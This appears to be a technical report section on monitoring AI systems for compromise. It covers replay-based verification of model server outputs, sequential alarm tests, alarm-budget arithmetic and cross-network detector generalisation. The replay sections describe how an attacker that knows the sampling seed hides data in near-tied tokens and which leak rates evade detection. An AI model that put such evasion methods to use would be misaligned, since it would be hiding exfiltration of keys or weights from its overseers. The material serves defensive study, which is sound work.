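| Safe | Score of −5 or higher | $\log_2$ of the number of safe tokens at that position |
| Suspicious | Lower score, but among the model's top-ranked tokens | $\log_2 8$ = 3 bits, with a cutoff of eight |
| Dangerous | Lower score and lower rank | about 17 bits, for a vocabulary of 150,000 |

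The third column makes the limit independent of any particular attack. If only one token is acceptable at some position, the attacker can hide nothing there. Two acceptable tokens allow one hidden bit, and four allow two bits. The sum over all positions in an answer is the most an attacker could hide in it with any encoding.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers put this total below 0.5% of the maximum, so a theft through the answers would take more than 200 times as long, for example more than a year instead of two days. If the maximum is 17 bits per token, 0.5% is about 0.085 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the defence's benefit, because an answer with 17 hidden bits in every token would be gibberish that a simple filter could catch. The gain is smaller against an attacker who already keeps the text readable. However, the limit is calculated for an attacker who knows the seed and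 has an exact copy of the model's probabilities, which real attackers may lack.

Prompts that make the output less predictable can also reduce the slowdown. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026), they cut it from 200 times to between 60 and 118 times, depending on the model. An outside accomplice can choose the prompts, so a defender should plan around the lower figures.

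The researchers report the false positive rate as below 0.01% in one summary and about 0.01% in another. Both figures count only honest tokens that the rule classifies as dangerous, but the chart behind the headline result also allows up to 0.5% of tokens to be classified as suspicious. Before the researchers added the rank condition, roughly 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score, ten times the final rate.

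Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the effect of such a rate in use. They replayed 250 harmless responses from each of four models, then sampled them at random to form 1,000 streams of 250 responses. The original rule doesn't specify how to combine evidence over time, so they raised an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. This produced false alarms on 98.4% of the streams for Llama-3.2-3B and on all of them for the other three models.

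That result is consistent with the stated rate. The 250 Llama responses contained 52,367 tokens, so a rate of 0.01% would produce about five dangerous ones. An alarm on 98.4% of streams implies that about four of the 250 responses contained a dangerous token. If each had just one, the rate was about 0.008%. The rule was probably about as accurate per token as stated, but a server may send millions of tokens a day, so raising an alarm for each dangerous one would produce constant alarms.

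### Adding up evidence across responses

The cumulative-sum rule for traffic counts has a similar problem, because an agent's sum will cross the threshold by chance if the defender monitors it for long enough. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed their replacement to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. It evaluates whole responses instead of tokens and multiplies together the evidence from successive responses.

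For each response, the verifier records the results of seven yes-or-no checks. The first is whether the response contains any mismatch. The other six are whether it contains a mismatch where the margin between the verifier's top two tokens was at least a given size. For Llama-3.2-3B, those minimum margins were 0.04, 0.12, 0.24, 0.47, 1.05 and 2.29, so a mismatch with a margin of 0.3 would meet the first four checks. Counting all mismatches equally would work badly, because between 41% and 87% of harmless responses contained at least one, depending on the model.

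Calibration used 250 harmless responses per model. The first 125 were used to set the distances, and the other 125 to measure how often each event happens on an honest server. A sample this small could make an event look rarer than it is, so the test uses a cautious upper limit, $q$, instead of the observed share. If no response triggered an event, $q$ would be 5.6% with 125 responses and 0.7% with 1,000, so calibrating on more responses could make the test more sensitive to rare events.

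For each event, the evidence starts at 1. After every response, the verifier multiplies it by

$1 + L(A - q)$

where $A$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and $L$ controls how strongly the evidence reacts. With $q = 0.05$ and $L = 5$, an event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 5 × 0.95 = 5.75, and a clean response multiplies it by 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75. The alarm sounds at 200. A run with one event might go like this:

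| Response | Event? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5.75 |
| 2 | no | 4.31 |
| 3 | no | 3.23 |
| 4 | yes | 18.6 |
| 5 | no | 13.9 |
| 6 | yes | 80.2 |
| 7 | no | 60.2 |
| 8 | no | 45.1 |
| 9 | yes | 259 |

Four events in nine responses are enough to raise an alarm. An honest server with a 5% event rate would average fewer than one event in nine responses. Three events in a row would reach only 190, which is too low for an alarm.

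The factors are balanced so that an honest server gains nothing on average. At an event rate of exactly 5%, the expected factor is 0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1, as in a fair bet. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets, starts with one coin and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200. The team allowed another 0.5% for the chance that calibration had set some $q$ too low, so the total probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

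A fixed $L$ of 5 would be a poor choice against a slow attacker. The evidence then grows in the long run only if more than about 14% of responses trigger the event. The full test therefore recalculates $L$ before each response:

$L = \frac{r - q}{q(1 - q)}$

$r$ is the share of past responses that triggered the event, adjusted slightly so that the first few don't count too heavily. An $L$ of 5 corresponds to an $r$ of about 29%. If $r$ is below $q$, the verifier sets $L$ to zero and the evidence doesn't change. It also caps $L$ at $0.5/q$, so one clean response can cut the evidence by at most half. The test keeps a separate total for each of the seven events and raises an alarm when the average of these totals reaches 200.

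### Attackers with and without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated two attackers. The first knew the model's logits but not the seed, so it could not tell which token the verifier would prescribe. The random numbers determined where its mismatches occurred, and some were at wide margins. The second knew the seed and deviated from the prescribed token only where the top two tokens were nearly tied, so its mismatches looked like honest ones. The team ran this attacker at three speeds, and to leak faster it had to change tokens at positions where the top two were less closely tied.

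The table shows the share of attacked streams that raised an alarm within 250 responses, with the leak rate in bits per token. The attacker without the seed triggered an alarm in every stream, so its column instead gives the median number of responses before the alarm.

| Model | Without the seed | With the seed, slowest | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 responses at 0.105 | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
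| Qwen3-32B | 9 responses at 0.183 | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 responses at 0.159 | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 responses at 0.120 | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

None of the harmless streams raised an alarm. The older three-tier rule caught none of the streams from the attacker without the seed. That attacker always chose from the model's most likely tokens, which the rule can classify as suspicious but never as dangerous. Honest sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token, and a mismatch on such a token does count as dangerous. An alarm based on the number of suspicious tokens might have worked better, but the team did not test one.

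The new test's failures are on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, and a small rounding difference could change which ones they use. About 1.7% of their tokens mismatched on honest servers, compared with about 0.5% for the other two models, and more of the mismatches came at wide margins. Calibration therefore set high values of $q$, which gave the attacker room to hide leaks. Four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

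The 2025 limit also comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B. It allows about 0.085 hidden bits per token, which is consistent with the attacker who had the seed staying undetected at 0.030. Keeping the seeds out of the attacker's reach is therefore probably more useful than improving the statistical test. The random numbers would have to come from an isolated system that a hijacked model server can't read, which is a harder design than logging the seed.

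The zero false alarms should also be read cautiously. All 1,000 streams for a model reuse the same 250 responses, which are too few to show rare kinds of honest behaviour. The server handled one request at a time, whereas a busy server combines requests in changing batches and would probably produce more mismatches. The prompts were ordinary chat messages of at most 512 tokens, while the purchasing agent's calls run from 12,000 to 19,000 tokens. However, prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the 2025 limit only slightly, which is somewhat reassuring.

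The 1% guarantee also holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and serving software stay as they were during calibration. An operator would need to recalibrate after each update, and if an attacker on the server were already leaking data by then, the new baseline would include the leak.

### What a slow leak can carry

At 0.03 bits per token, the damage depends almost entirely on the size of what the attacker wants:

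| Stolen data | Size in bits | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 256 | about 8,500 |
| The purchasing agent's contract record, 3,600 characters | 28,800 | 960,000 |
| An 8-billion-parameter model, 16 GB | $1.28 \times 10^{11}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| A terabyte of model weights | $8 \times 10^{12}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{14}$ |

A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens, would need almost three years to leak a terabyte of weights, even if the attacker could read every answer and every answer carried hidden data. The theft could take less time because thieves can compress the weights first, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) demonstrates. Still, replay slows this route enough to give other defences a chance to stop the theft.

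Keys, however, are small enough to leak quickly. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 280 tokens per response, so an undetected attacker could send a 256-bit key in about 30 responses. Even if an alarm is raised, it may come too late. For Qwen3-32B at the middle speed, the median alarm came after 85 responses of about 447 tokens each. By then the attacker could have sent about 980 bits, nearly four keys.

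These figures assume that the verifier replays every response. The 2025 paper that gave the limit also estimated that one verifier GPU for about 200,000 serving GPUs would be enough to detect weight theft, because a large theft has to alter many responses. If the verifier replayed only one response in 100, the median alarm in the Qwen3-32B example would come after about 8,500 responses. By then about 12 kilobytes could have leaked, which is a tiny part of a model but enough for hundreds of keys.

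Both simulated attackers also needed an accomplice who received the model's token probabilities along with the text. Some commercial services don't return these probabilities, which would block the versions tested but not every possible one. Any accomplice needs access to the answers, so the risk is greatest for servers that take requests from the public. Keeping login keys off the model server is the safest course, since an attacker would then have only larger data to steal, which takes longer to leak.

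## Setting an alarm threshold and sizing the test

Most of the detectors described so far give each session, agent or response a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. That threshold determines how many alarms the security team must read each day. A false positive rate that looks tiny can still produce more alarms than the team can read, and most published tests are too small to show whether a detector's rate is low enough.

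### From error rates to a daily workload

Suppose a fleet runs 200,000 sessions a day, and 20 of them are compromised. The operator uses Deep Fingerprinting, which had a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011 on ANT, where agents given attack tasks stood in for hijacked ones. At those rates, it would catch 0.85 × 20 = 17 compromised sessions a day and flag 0.011 × 199,980, or about 2,200, harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

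On ANT, nearly 90% of its alarms were real, because the base rate there was almost one in ten instead of one in 10,000. With base rate $b$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, a share $bR$ of all sessions produces true alarms and a share $(1-b)F$ produces false ones, so

$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$

The number of sessions cancels out, so a larger fleet has the same precision but more alarms to read. The table applies the formula to the example fleet at several false positive rates.

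| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Hours at ten minutes per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 17 | 2,200 | 0.8% | 370 |
| 0.001 | 17 | 200 | 8% | 36 |
| 0.0001 | 17 | 20 | 46% | 6 |
| 0.00001 | 17 | 2 | 89% | 3 |

The table assumes that recall stays at 0.85 throughout. A stricter threshold would normally catch fewer compromises, but Li and colleagues tested too few harmless sessions to measure how much recall would fall.

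*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) assumes that a first look at an alert takes ten minutes and that half of all alerts need another two hours. At that rate, even 37 alarms would take about 43 hours, or a day's work for five or six people. For comparison, *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 security alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, though it notes that some reported volumes exceed 10,000.

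*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect recall, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of 66%, and 1 in 1,000 gives about 2%. Recall has a much smaller effect. Cutting it from 1 to 0.7 at the lower false positive rate reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson also expected staff to stop trusting a detector well before they ran out of time to check its alarms, based on studies of power stations and factories, because nobody had run the experiment with security staff.

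Twenty compromised sessions a day is probably too high an assumption. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre with thousands of servers and found only 11 successful attacks, about one every five months. At that rate, a detector that raised 20 false alarms a day would raise nearly 3,000 for every successful attack. No comparable count exists for agent fleets.

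Some useless alarms are correct detections. About 49% of the centre's alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 correctly identified something that had a harmless explanation, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Only 0.01% came from successful attacks. An evaluation that labels every session as either harmless or malicious leaves out these intermediate cases, which analysts still have to read.

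### What a small test can support

Deep Fingerprinting's false positive rate of 0.011 rests on two false alarms in 189 harmless sessions. Another 189 sessions might easily have produced none or five. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. Here are the intervals for ANT and what they would mean for the example fleet:

| Test result | True rate could be | On the example fleet |
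|---|---|---|
| 2 false alarms in 189 harmless sessions | 0.1% to 3.8% | about 250 to 7,500 false alarms a day |
| No false alarms in 189 harmless sessions | up to 1.6% | up to about 3,100 false alarms a day |
| 17 of 20 malicious sessions caught | 62% to 97% | 12 to 19 of the 20 compromises caught |

Five of the classifiers tested on ANT raised no false alarms, but zero false alarms rather than two is weak evidence of a lower false-alarm rate. If two detectors have the same true false-alarm rate and raise two false alarms between them, both will come from the same detector half the time.

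The limit for a test with no false alarms is easy to derive. If the true rate is $F$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent harmless sessions is $(1-F)^n$. The limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx \frac{3}{n}$

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.0001, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the tester needs about 47,000 sessions, and with two, about 63,000. ANT cost $2,176.50 to collect, or about 70 cents a session, so 30,000 sessions made in the same way would cost about $21,000.

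The operator of the example fleet could record 30,000 real sessions in under four hours, but about three of them would be compromised, so somebody would have to investigate every flagged session before counting it as a false alarm. A four-hour recording would also miss jobs that run at night or at the end of the month.

Real sessions aren't independent either. If 100 agents each supply 300 sessions and one agent's sessions resemble one another even slightly, the test contains less information than its size suggests. Statisticians estimate the effective size as

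$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$

where $m$ is the number of sessions per agent and $\rho$ is the correlation between false alarms in two sessions of the same agent. With $\rho$ at only 0.01, the 30,000 sessions are worth about 7,500, and a test without false alarms shows only that the rate is below about 0.04%. More agents would therefore help more than more sessions from the same agents.

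Measuring recall takes a much smaller test, but the compromised sessions are harder to get. Measuring a recall near 0.85 to within five percentage points takes about 200 of them, plus about 200 more for each kind of attack reported separately.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest method is to score $n$ harmless sessions and put the threshold just above the highest score. This produces no false alarms on that set, but later harmless sessions can still exceed the threshold. If the next harmless session comes from the same source, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it will exceed the threshold with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 189 sessions that is 0.53%, or about 1,050 false alarms a day on the example fleet. With 30,000 sessions it is about seven a day. The sequential test for model servers has a guaranteed limit on false alarms, but most session classifiers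 don't, so their false alarm rate depends heavily on how many harmless sessions are used to set the threshold.

A defender can also start from the number of false alarms the team can accept and set the threshold to match. A more useful measure than AUROC is then recall at a fixed alarm budget, which is the share of compromises a detector finds without exceeding that number. AUROC doesn't help with this choice. The two best classifiers that Zavrak tested on tool calls have nearly equal AUROCs, but at their default thresholds they would raise about 14,000 and 38,000 false alarms a day on the example fleet.

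Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used a budget of ten false alarms a day on data from a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. The network was modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. The table compares each method at its own threshold with the same method held to the budget. "Fusion" adds up weak signals about the same person or machine. Graph fusion also passes some of the risk to whatever that person or machine is connected to.

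| Method | False alarms a day at its own threshold | Recall at its own threshold | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless cases | 62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Fusion that discounts common signals | 30 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Graph fusion using the rules with exceptions | 19 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

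Signatures had the highest recall at their own threshold but found no attacks within the false-alarm budget. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, they found only 1% of the attacks.

The last column is slightly optimistic because it uses the correct answers for each simulated network to find its best threshold, whereas a real team has to choose a threshold beforehand. When Canale set thresholds on three simulated networks and applied them to seven others, the main fusion methods averaged between 8.7 and 11 false alarms a day, but each went over ten on two to four of the seven. A team that can handle ten false alarms a day should probably set its threshold for five or six.

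Detecting attacks within a fixed false-alarm budget also gets harder as the fleet grows. When the simulated company had ten times the people and traffic, one method's recall within ten false alarms fell from 0.62 to 0.32. The team could still read only as many alarms as before, so each attack had to stand out from ten times as much harmless activity.

Researchers define budgets differently. *ADSAGE* (2020), a study of insider threats, counts every user an analyst investigates in a day, whether or not the suspicion is correct. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) reports 90% recall at a daily budget of 250, which would take a large team to investigate. Reviewing a fixed number of top-ranked cases each day makes the workload predictable, but on a day when many agents are compromised, some will fall below the cut-off.

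### Grouping alarms by agent

One compromise can set off many alarms. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server at the supercomputing centre and used it to scan other networks, which set off 1,101 alerts. These appear to be nearly all of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks over 20 months. If the centre had grouped alerts by machine, almost all of the 1,114 would have been a single case. That case would have been easy to spot, because the average machine had 0.14 alerts in four hours.

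Grouping can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the example fleet has 2,000 agents that each run 100 sessions a day, and that false alarms strike sessions independently. The number of harmless agents the team would have to investigate each day is then:

| False positive rate per session | Agents with at least one alarm | Agents with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 1,340 | 600 |
| 0.001 | 190 | 9 |
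| 0.0001 | 20 | 0.1 |

Requiring two alarms lets the operator accept a false positive rate of 0.001 per session instead of 0.0001 and still investigate fewer harmless agents. The looser threshold should also catch more of the compromised sessions. However, an agent hijacked for only one session would set off at most one alarm and go undetected. The real numbers in the last column would also be higher, because an agent with an unusual job tends to set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

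Alerts from several different detection rules may be better evidence than a large number of alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) compared simple ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets, mostly from test networks with simulated users. The best single measure was the number of different rules that had fired on the same machine within about an hour, which had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the severity label on each rule. On one dataset with 44 true alerts among 9,186, a combination of five such measures ranked 43 of the 44 in the top tenth of the list, while severity ranked about 29 there. That top tenth still contained about 919 alerts, more than 95% of them false.

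A team can save more time by not checking the same case twice. Google's insider-threat system, which Kantchelian and colleagues describe, found more attackers at every budget when it skipped people whom analysts had investigated in the past week. However, someone investigated just before starting an attack could then go unchecked for a week. An operator monitoring agents could end an agent's exemption as soon as it triggers a new kind of alarm.

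### Time to detection

A compromise counts toward recall whether the alarm comes after a minute or a month. The delay includes the time the detector takes to collect enough evidence, the time the alarm waits for an analyst, and the time the analyst takes to recognise what it means. In the break-in at the supercomputing centre, the attacker found an open database at 3:42 a.m. and the first alert came at 3:44, so a faster detector would have saved at most two minutes. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11, after it had made more than 5,000 connections to guess passwords on other machines.

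A long queue makes this worse. Three analysts who spend ten minutes on each alarm can read 18 an hour. At a false positive rate of 0.011, the example fleet produces about 92 false alarms an hour, so the queue grows all day and the analysts may never get to a real alarm. At 0.0001, it produces fewer than two an hour. Working hours also matter, because attacks on the centre began more often outside them, while staff discovered most attacks during them, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

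Some detectors trade speed for accuracy. Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts best when they looked at the alerts before and after each one, which means a 30-minute wait with a one-hour window. Using only earlier alerts lowered the average AUROC from 0.92 to 0.75. A 30-minute delay is acceptable for detecting slow data theft but too long for the purchasing agent, which could email a contract in seconds.

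Average detection times can mislead because they usually leave out missed attacks. Suppose a detector catches three of five compromises, after 2, 10 and 30 minutes. The median for those it caught is 10 minutes, but if the two misses count as never detected, the median is 30. At the supercomputing centre, network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks. The share of all compromises caught within a minute, an hour and a day is a clearer measure.

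### Combining two sensors

An operator with two sensors, such as a traffic classifier and a gateway detector, can raise an alarm when either one flags a session or only when both do. Suppose each has a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011. If their errors are independent, the rates follow from multiplication:

| Rule | Recall | True alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
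| One sensor alone | 0.85 | 17 | 2,200 |
| Either sensor: $1-(1-R)^2$ and $1-(1-F)^2$ | 0.98 | 19.6 | 4,400 |
| Both sensors: $R^2$ and $F^2$ | 0.72 | 14.5 | 24 |

The large estimated benefit of requiring both sensors to flag a session depends on the assumption that they are independent. Among harmless sessions, a flag from one sensor must make a flag from the other no more likely, and the same must hold among compromised sessions. But both sensors might well react to the same harmless oddity, such as an agent that has just received a new tool. If half of one sensor's false alarms also trigger the other, the pair raises about 1,100 false alarms a day instead of 24.

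Missed attacks can overlap too. Four of the ANT classifiers, with recalls between 0.25 and 0.30, detected only the web attacks. Together they caught only about 30% of the malicious sessions, no more than the best of them alone, whereas they would have caught 72% if their errors were independent. Sensors that read different kinds of evidence are less likely to miss the same attacks. The operator can measure the overlap in false alarms by running both sensors on the same harmless sessions and counting how often both raise an alarm.

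Fusion extends the idea to many weak signals. Canale gives each person or machine a risk $r$ that starts at zero, and updates it for each new signal of weight $w$:

$r \leftarrow 1 - (1-r)(1-w)$

Under this formula, known as noisy-OR, one signal of weight 0.6 gives a risk of 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.84. The formula also treats signals as independent, so an event that triggers two rules counts twice. A very common signal can push almost anyone over the threshold. To reduce the effect of common signals, Canale divided each signal's score by $1 + f/10$, where $f$ is the number of times a day its rule fires. A score of 0.8 then becomes a weight of 0.67 if the rule fires twice a day, and 0.03 if it fires 300 times. With at most ten false alarms a day, recall was 0.02 when Canale added the signals, 0.10 with noisy-OR and 0.49 with the discount for common rules.

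The risk also has to fade, or old signals will accumulate on every busy machine. When Canale lengthened the risk's half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. A short half-life keeps the workload down, but an attacker who leaves long gaps between steps can escape detection.

### What an evaluation should report

Anyone judging a detector needs the following to work out what it would do on their own network:

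- The unit the detector judges, such as a flow, a session or an agent over a day, and how many harmless and compromised units the test contained.
- The four counts behind every rate, with confidence intervals, and the number of separate agents and tasks they came from.
- Precision at a stated, realistic base rate, and the number of false alarms a day for a fleet of a stated size.
- Recall at a fixed alarm budget, and whether the budget counts only false alarms or every case an analyst opens.
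- How the researchers chose the threshold. They should fix it on data recorded before the test data, and El Mahdaouy and colleagues add that any rescaling of the inputs should also use only past data.
- Recall for each kind of attack, since one easy kind can dominate the total.
- The share of all compromises caught within a minute, an hour and a day, measured from the attacker's first action.
- For combined sensors, how often they raise false alarms on the same sessions and miss the same attacks.

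## Testing whether a detector works on another network

To estimate a daily alarm workload, an operator has to assume a recall and a false positive rate, usually from a published test. Researchers measure those rates on traffic from their own machines, and a detector can behave very differently on someone else's. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, classifiers that scored above 0.9 on the dataset they were trained on usually lost a large part of that score on a second dataset.

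### What changes between networks

Most public data on network attacks comes from testbeds, which are networks that researchers build to run attacks safely. A classifier can use any difference between a testbed's harmless and malicious traffic, including differences that only reflect how the researchers built the testbed.

A packet's time-to-live (TTL) is a good example. Each router on the path reduces it by one, so that a lost packet eventually expires. The sender's operating system sets the starting value, which is commonly 64 on Linux and macOS, 128 on Windows and 255 on some network equipment (Atif and Ali, 2026, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*). The value that arrives therefore depends on the sender's operating system and distance, not on what the sender is doing.

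Suppose a testbed's attack machine runs Linux two routers away from the sensor, and the testbed's office computers run Windows one router away. Every attack packet arrives with a TTL of 62 and every harmless one with 127, so the rule "below 100 means attack" makes no mistakes. At a company whose agents run on Linux servers, the same rule would flag every agent and miss an intruder on a Windows laptop. UNSW-NB15, a widely used dataset, has this flaw because different machines generated its harmless and attack traffic.

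Agent traffic can contain similar clues. In ANT, the agents attacked a practice website inside isolated containers, so the site was probably much closer to them than a real target would be and answered faster. A classifier that uses packet times could partly be detecting that the target is nearby. Li and colleagues also ran some harmless tasks against simulated local services, which makes the clue less reliable, and they acknowledge that timing may differ in real deployments. Two of their classifiers, YaTC and NetMamba, read header bytes, which normally include the TTL. Anyone who reuses the dataset should check that the preprocessing hides that field as well as the addresses.

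The attacks also differ between networks. UNSW-NB15 consists mainly of quiet attacks, such as exploits and probes, while CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a Canadian dataset, contains traffic floods and password guessing. Only the broad category "denial of service" appears in both, so training a classifier on one dataset exposes it to almost none of the attacks in the other.

Capture settings can also remove or distort information. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested classifiers on an industrial dataset whose flow records contained no TCP flags, the markers that open and close a connection, so they had to fill those columns with zeros.

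A less obvious problem is that datasets define their labels differently. In ANT, a session is malicious if the agent obeyed a harmful instruction, whereas the unsafe sessions in ATBench include some in which the agent only made a mistake. A detector's verdict on a session could therefore be right by one definition and wrong by the other.

### Two networks in both directions

Atif and Ali trained two classifiers on each of the Australian and Canadian datasets and tested them on both. One was XGBoost, and the other was RoBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned to read each flow as a line of text listing every feature's name and value. They drew 50,000 harmless flows and 50,000 attacks from each dataset. Another team had already converted both datasets to the same 43 columns of NetFlow, a common format for flow records, so differences in format could not explain a drop in performance from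 one dataset to the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Australian | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Canadian | Canadian | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Australian | Canadian | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Canadian | Australian | 0.073 | 0.060 |

The two classifiers are practically tied at home, and on either network nobody could have predicted the other rows from the home scores. (The study's third test, of deliberate evasion, put RoBERTa ahead.)

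RoBERTa's 0.658 looks like a partial success until one compares it with a classifier that always answers "attack". If a share $p$ of the test set consists of attacks, that classifier has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$

When attacks and harmless flows are equal in number, flagging every flow as an attack gives an F1 score of 0.667, slightly higher than RoBERTa's. RoBERTa flagged most of the traffic, including 38,780 of the 50,000 harmless flows, and its balanced accuracy was 0.548. XGBoost caught the same share of attacks, 87%, but its false positive rate was 27%, compared with 78% for RoBERTa.

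Even XGBoost would raise too many false alarms to be usable in practice. Its false positive rate rose almost 50-fold, from 0.57% on the network it was trained on to about 27% on the Canadian network. At that rate, a session detector would raise about 55,000 false alarms a day on the example fleet of 200,000 daily sessions.

The classifiers failed in the opposite way when they moved from Canada to Australia. They flagged almost nothing and caught less than 4% of the attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that a classifier trained on floods learns that attacks have high volume, and so misses low-volume exploits. That is plausible, but they couldn't check it because they recorded only whether each flow was an attack, not which kind. Counting how many attacks of each kind the classifiers caught would settle the question with little effort. The ANT classifiers that recognised only web attacks may have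 a similar weakness.

### Removing the suspicious features

A natural remedy is to delete features, such as TTL, that identify the testbed. Atif and Ali looked for them by testing how well each feature alone, using a single cut-off, could separate attacks from harmless traffic. They suspected any feature with an F1 above 0.90. They removed the suspect features in stages, and at each stage they trained XGBoost on the Australian data and tested it on both networks.

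| Features removed | Features left | F1 at home | F1 on the Canadian network | Canadian attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.049 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.028 | 98.5% |
| TTL, packet lengths, server's TCP flags and TCP window sizes | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.812 | 12.9% |

Removing TTL did not fix the problem, and neither did removing the packet lengths as well. F1 on the other network jumped only after the last three features were also removed. The score on the home network barely changed throughout, so it did not indicate that the first two versions would miss nearly every attack elsewhere.

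Atif and Ali conclude that the misleading information is spread across many features, and that packet lengths may also carry some useful information that transfers. Their results also allow a simpler explanation, that the last three features caused most of the harm by themselves. TCP window size, the amount of data a machine will accept at once, depends partly on the operating system, as TTL does. Removing only those three features would distinguish the two explanations, but Atif and Ali did not try it. The fall from 0.049 to 0.028 is weak evidence that packet lengths help, because both versions missed more than 96% of the attacks.

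The way they chose the final feature set also inflates the score of 0.812. They kept the 29-feature version because it did best on the Canadian network, then reported its score on that same network. A defender installing the detector on a new network would have no labelled attacks from it and could not choose this way. Choosing by the home score, the defender would have picked one of the other two versions and got an F1 below 0.05.

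The same 29 features scored 0.073 in the opposite direction. That result is less affected because nobody chose the features to suit it. A fair test needs at least three networks: one for training, one for choosing features and settings, and one that nobody uses until the end. XGBoost gave identical results with four different random seeds, but this does not show how well it would do on a third network.

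### Results from other networks

Hakim and colleagues ran a similar test on industrial networks, which connect sensors and machinery. They trained a decision tree and three tiny neural networks on one dataset and tested them on two others: Gotham, from 104 internet-connected devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests standard classifiers on UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, which contains traffic from connected devices. Neither study reports the score of a classifier that labels everything an attack, but readers can calculate it from the published figures.

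| Study and test | Classifier | F1 at home | F1 on the other network | Always answering "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakim and colleagues, Gotham | Four small models | 0.97 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Hakim and colleagues, WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | Four small models | 0.97 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Hossain and colleagues, UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT | Random forest | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Hossain and colleagues, UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT | Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.875 | 0.88 |
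| Hossain and colleagues, TON_IoT to UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Logistic regression's high score in the fourth row, 0.875, is what a detector with no information would get, because about 78% of the TON_IoT test records were attacks and the classifier labelled nearly everything an attack. Only two of Hakim and colleagues' models, both on Gotham, clearly beat that baseline.

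Another weakness of Hossain and colleagues' comparison is that their classifiers used every feature on the home network but only the seven that both datasets share, such as duration and byte counts, on the other network. Some of the drop may therefore come from the missing features. Training and testing on the home network with the same seven features would have separated this effect from the effect of changing networks.

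Earlier research had shown that the destination port alone could give high accuracy on a benchmark, so Hakim and colleagues also replaced port numbers with four groups (none, well-known, registered and dynamic) to keep classifiers from relying on them. The classifiers relied on the groups instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was "no destination port", which applied to 40.5% of the attack traffic in the training dataset, 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

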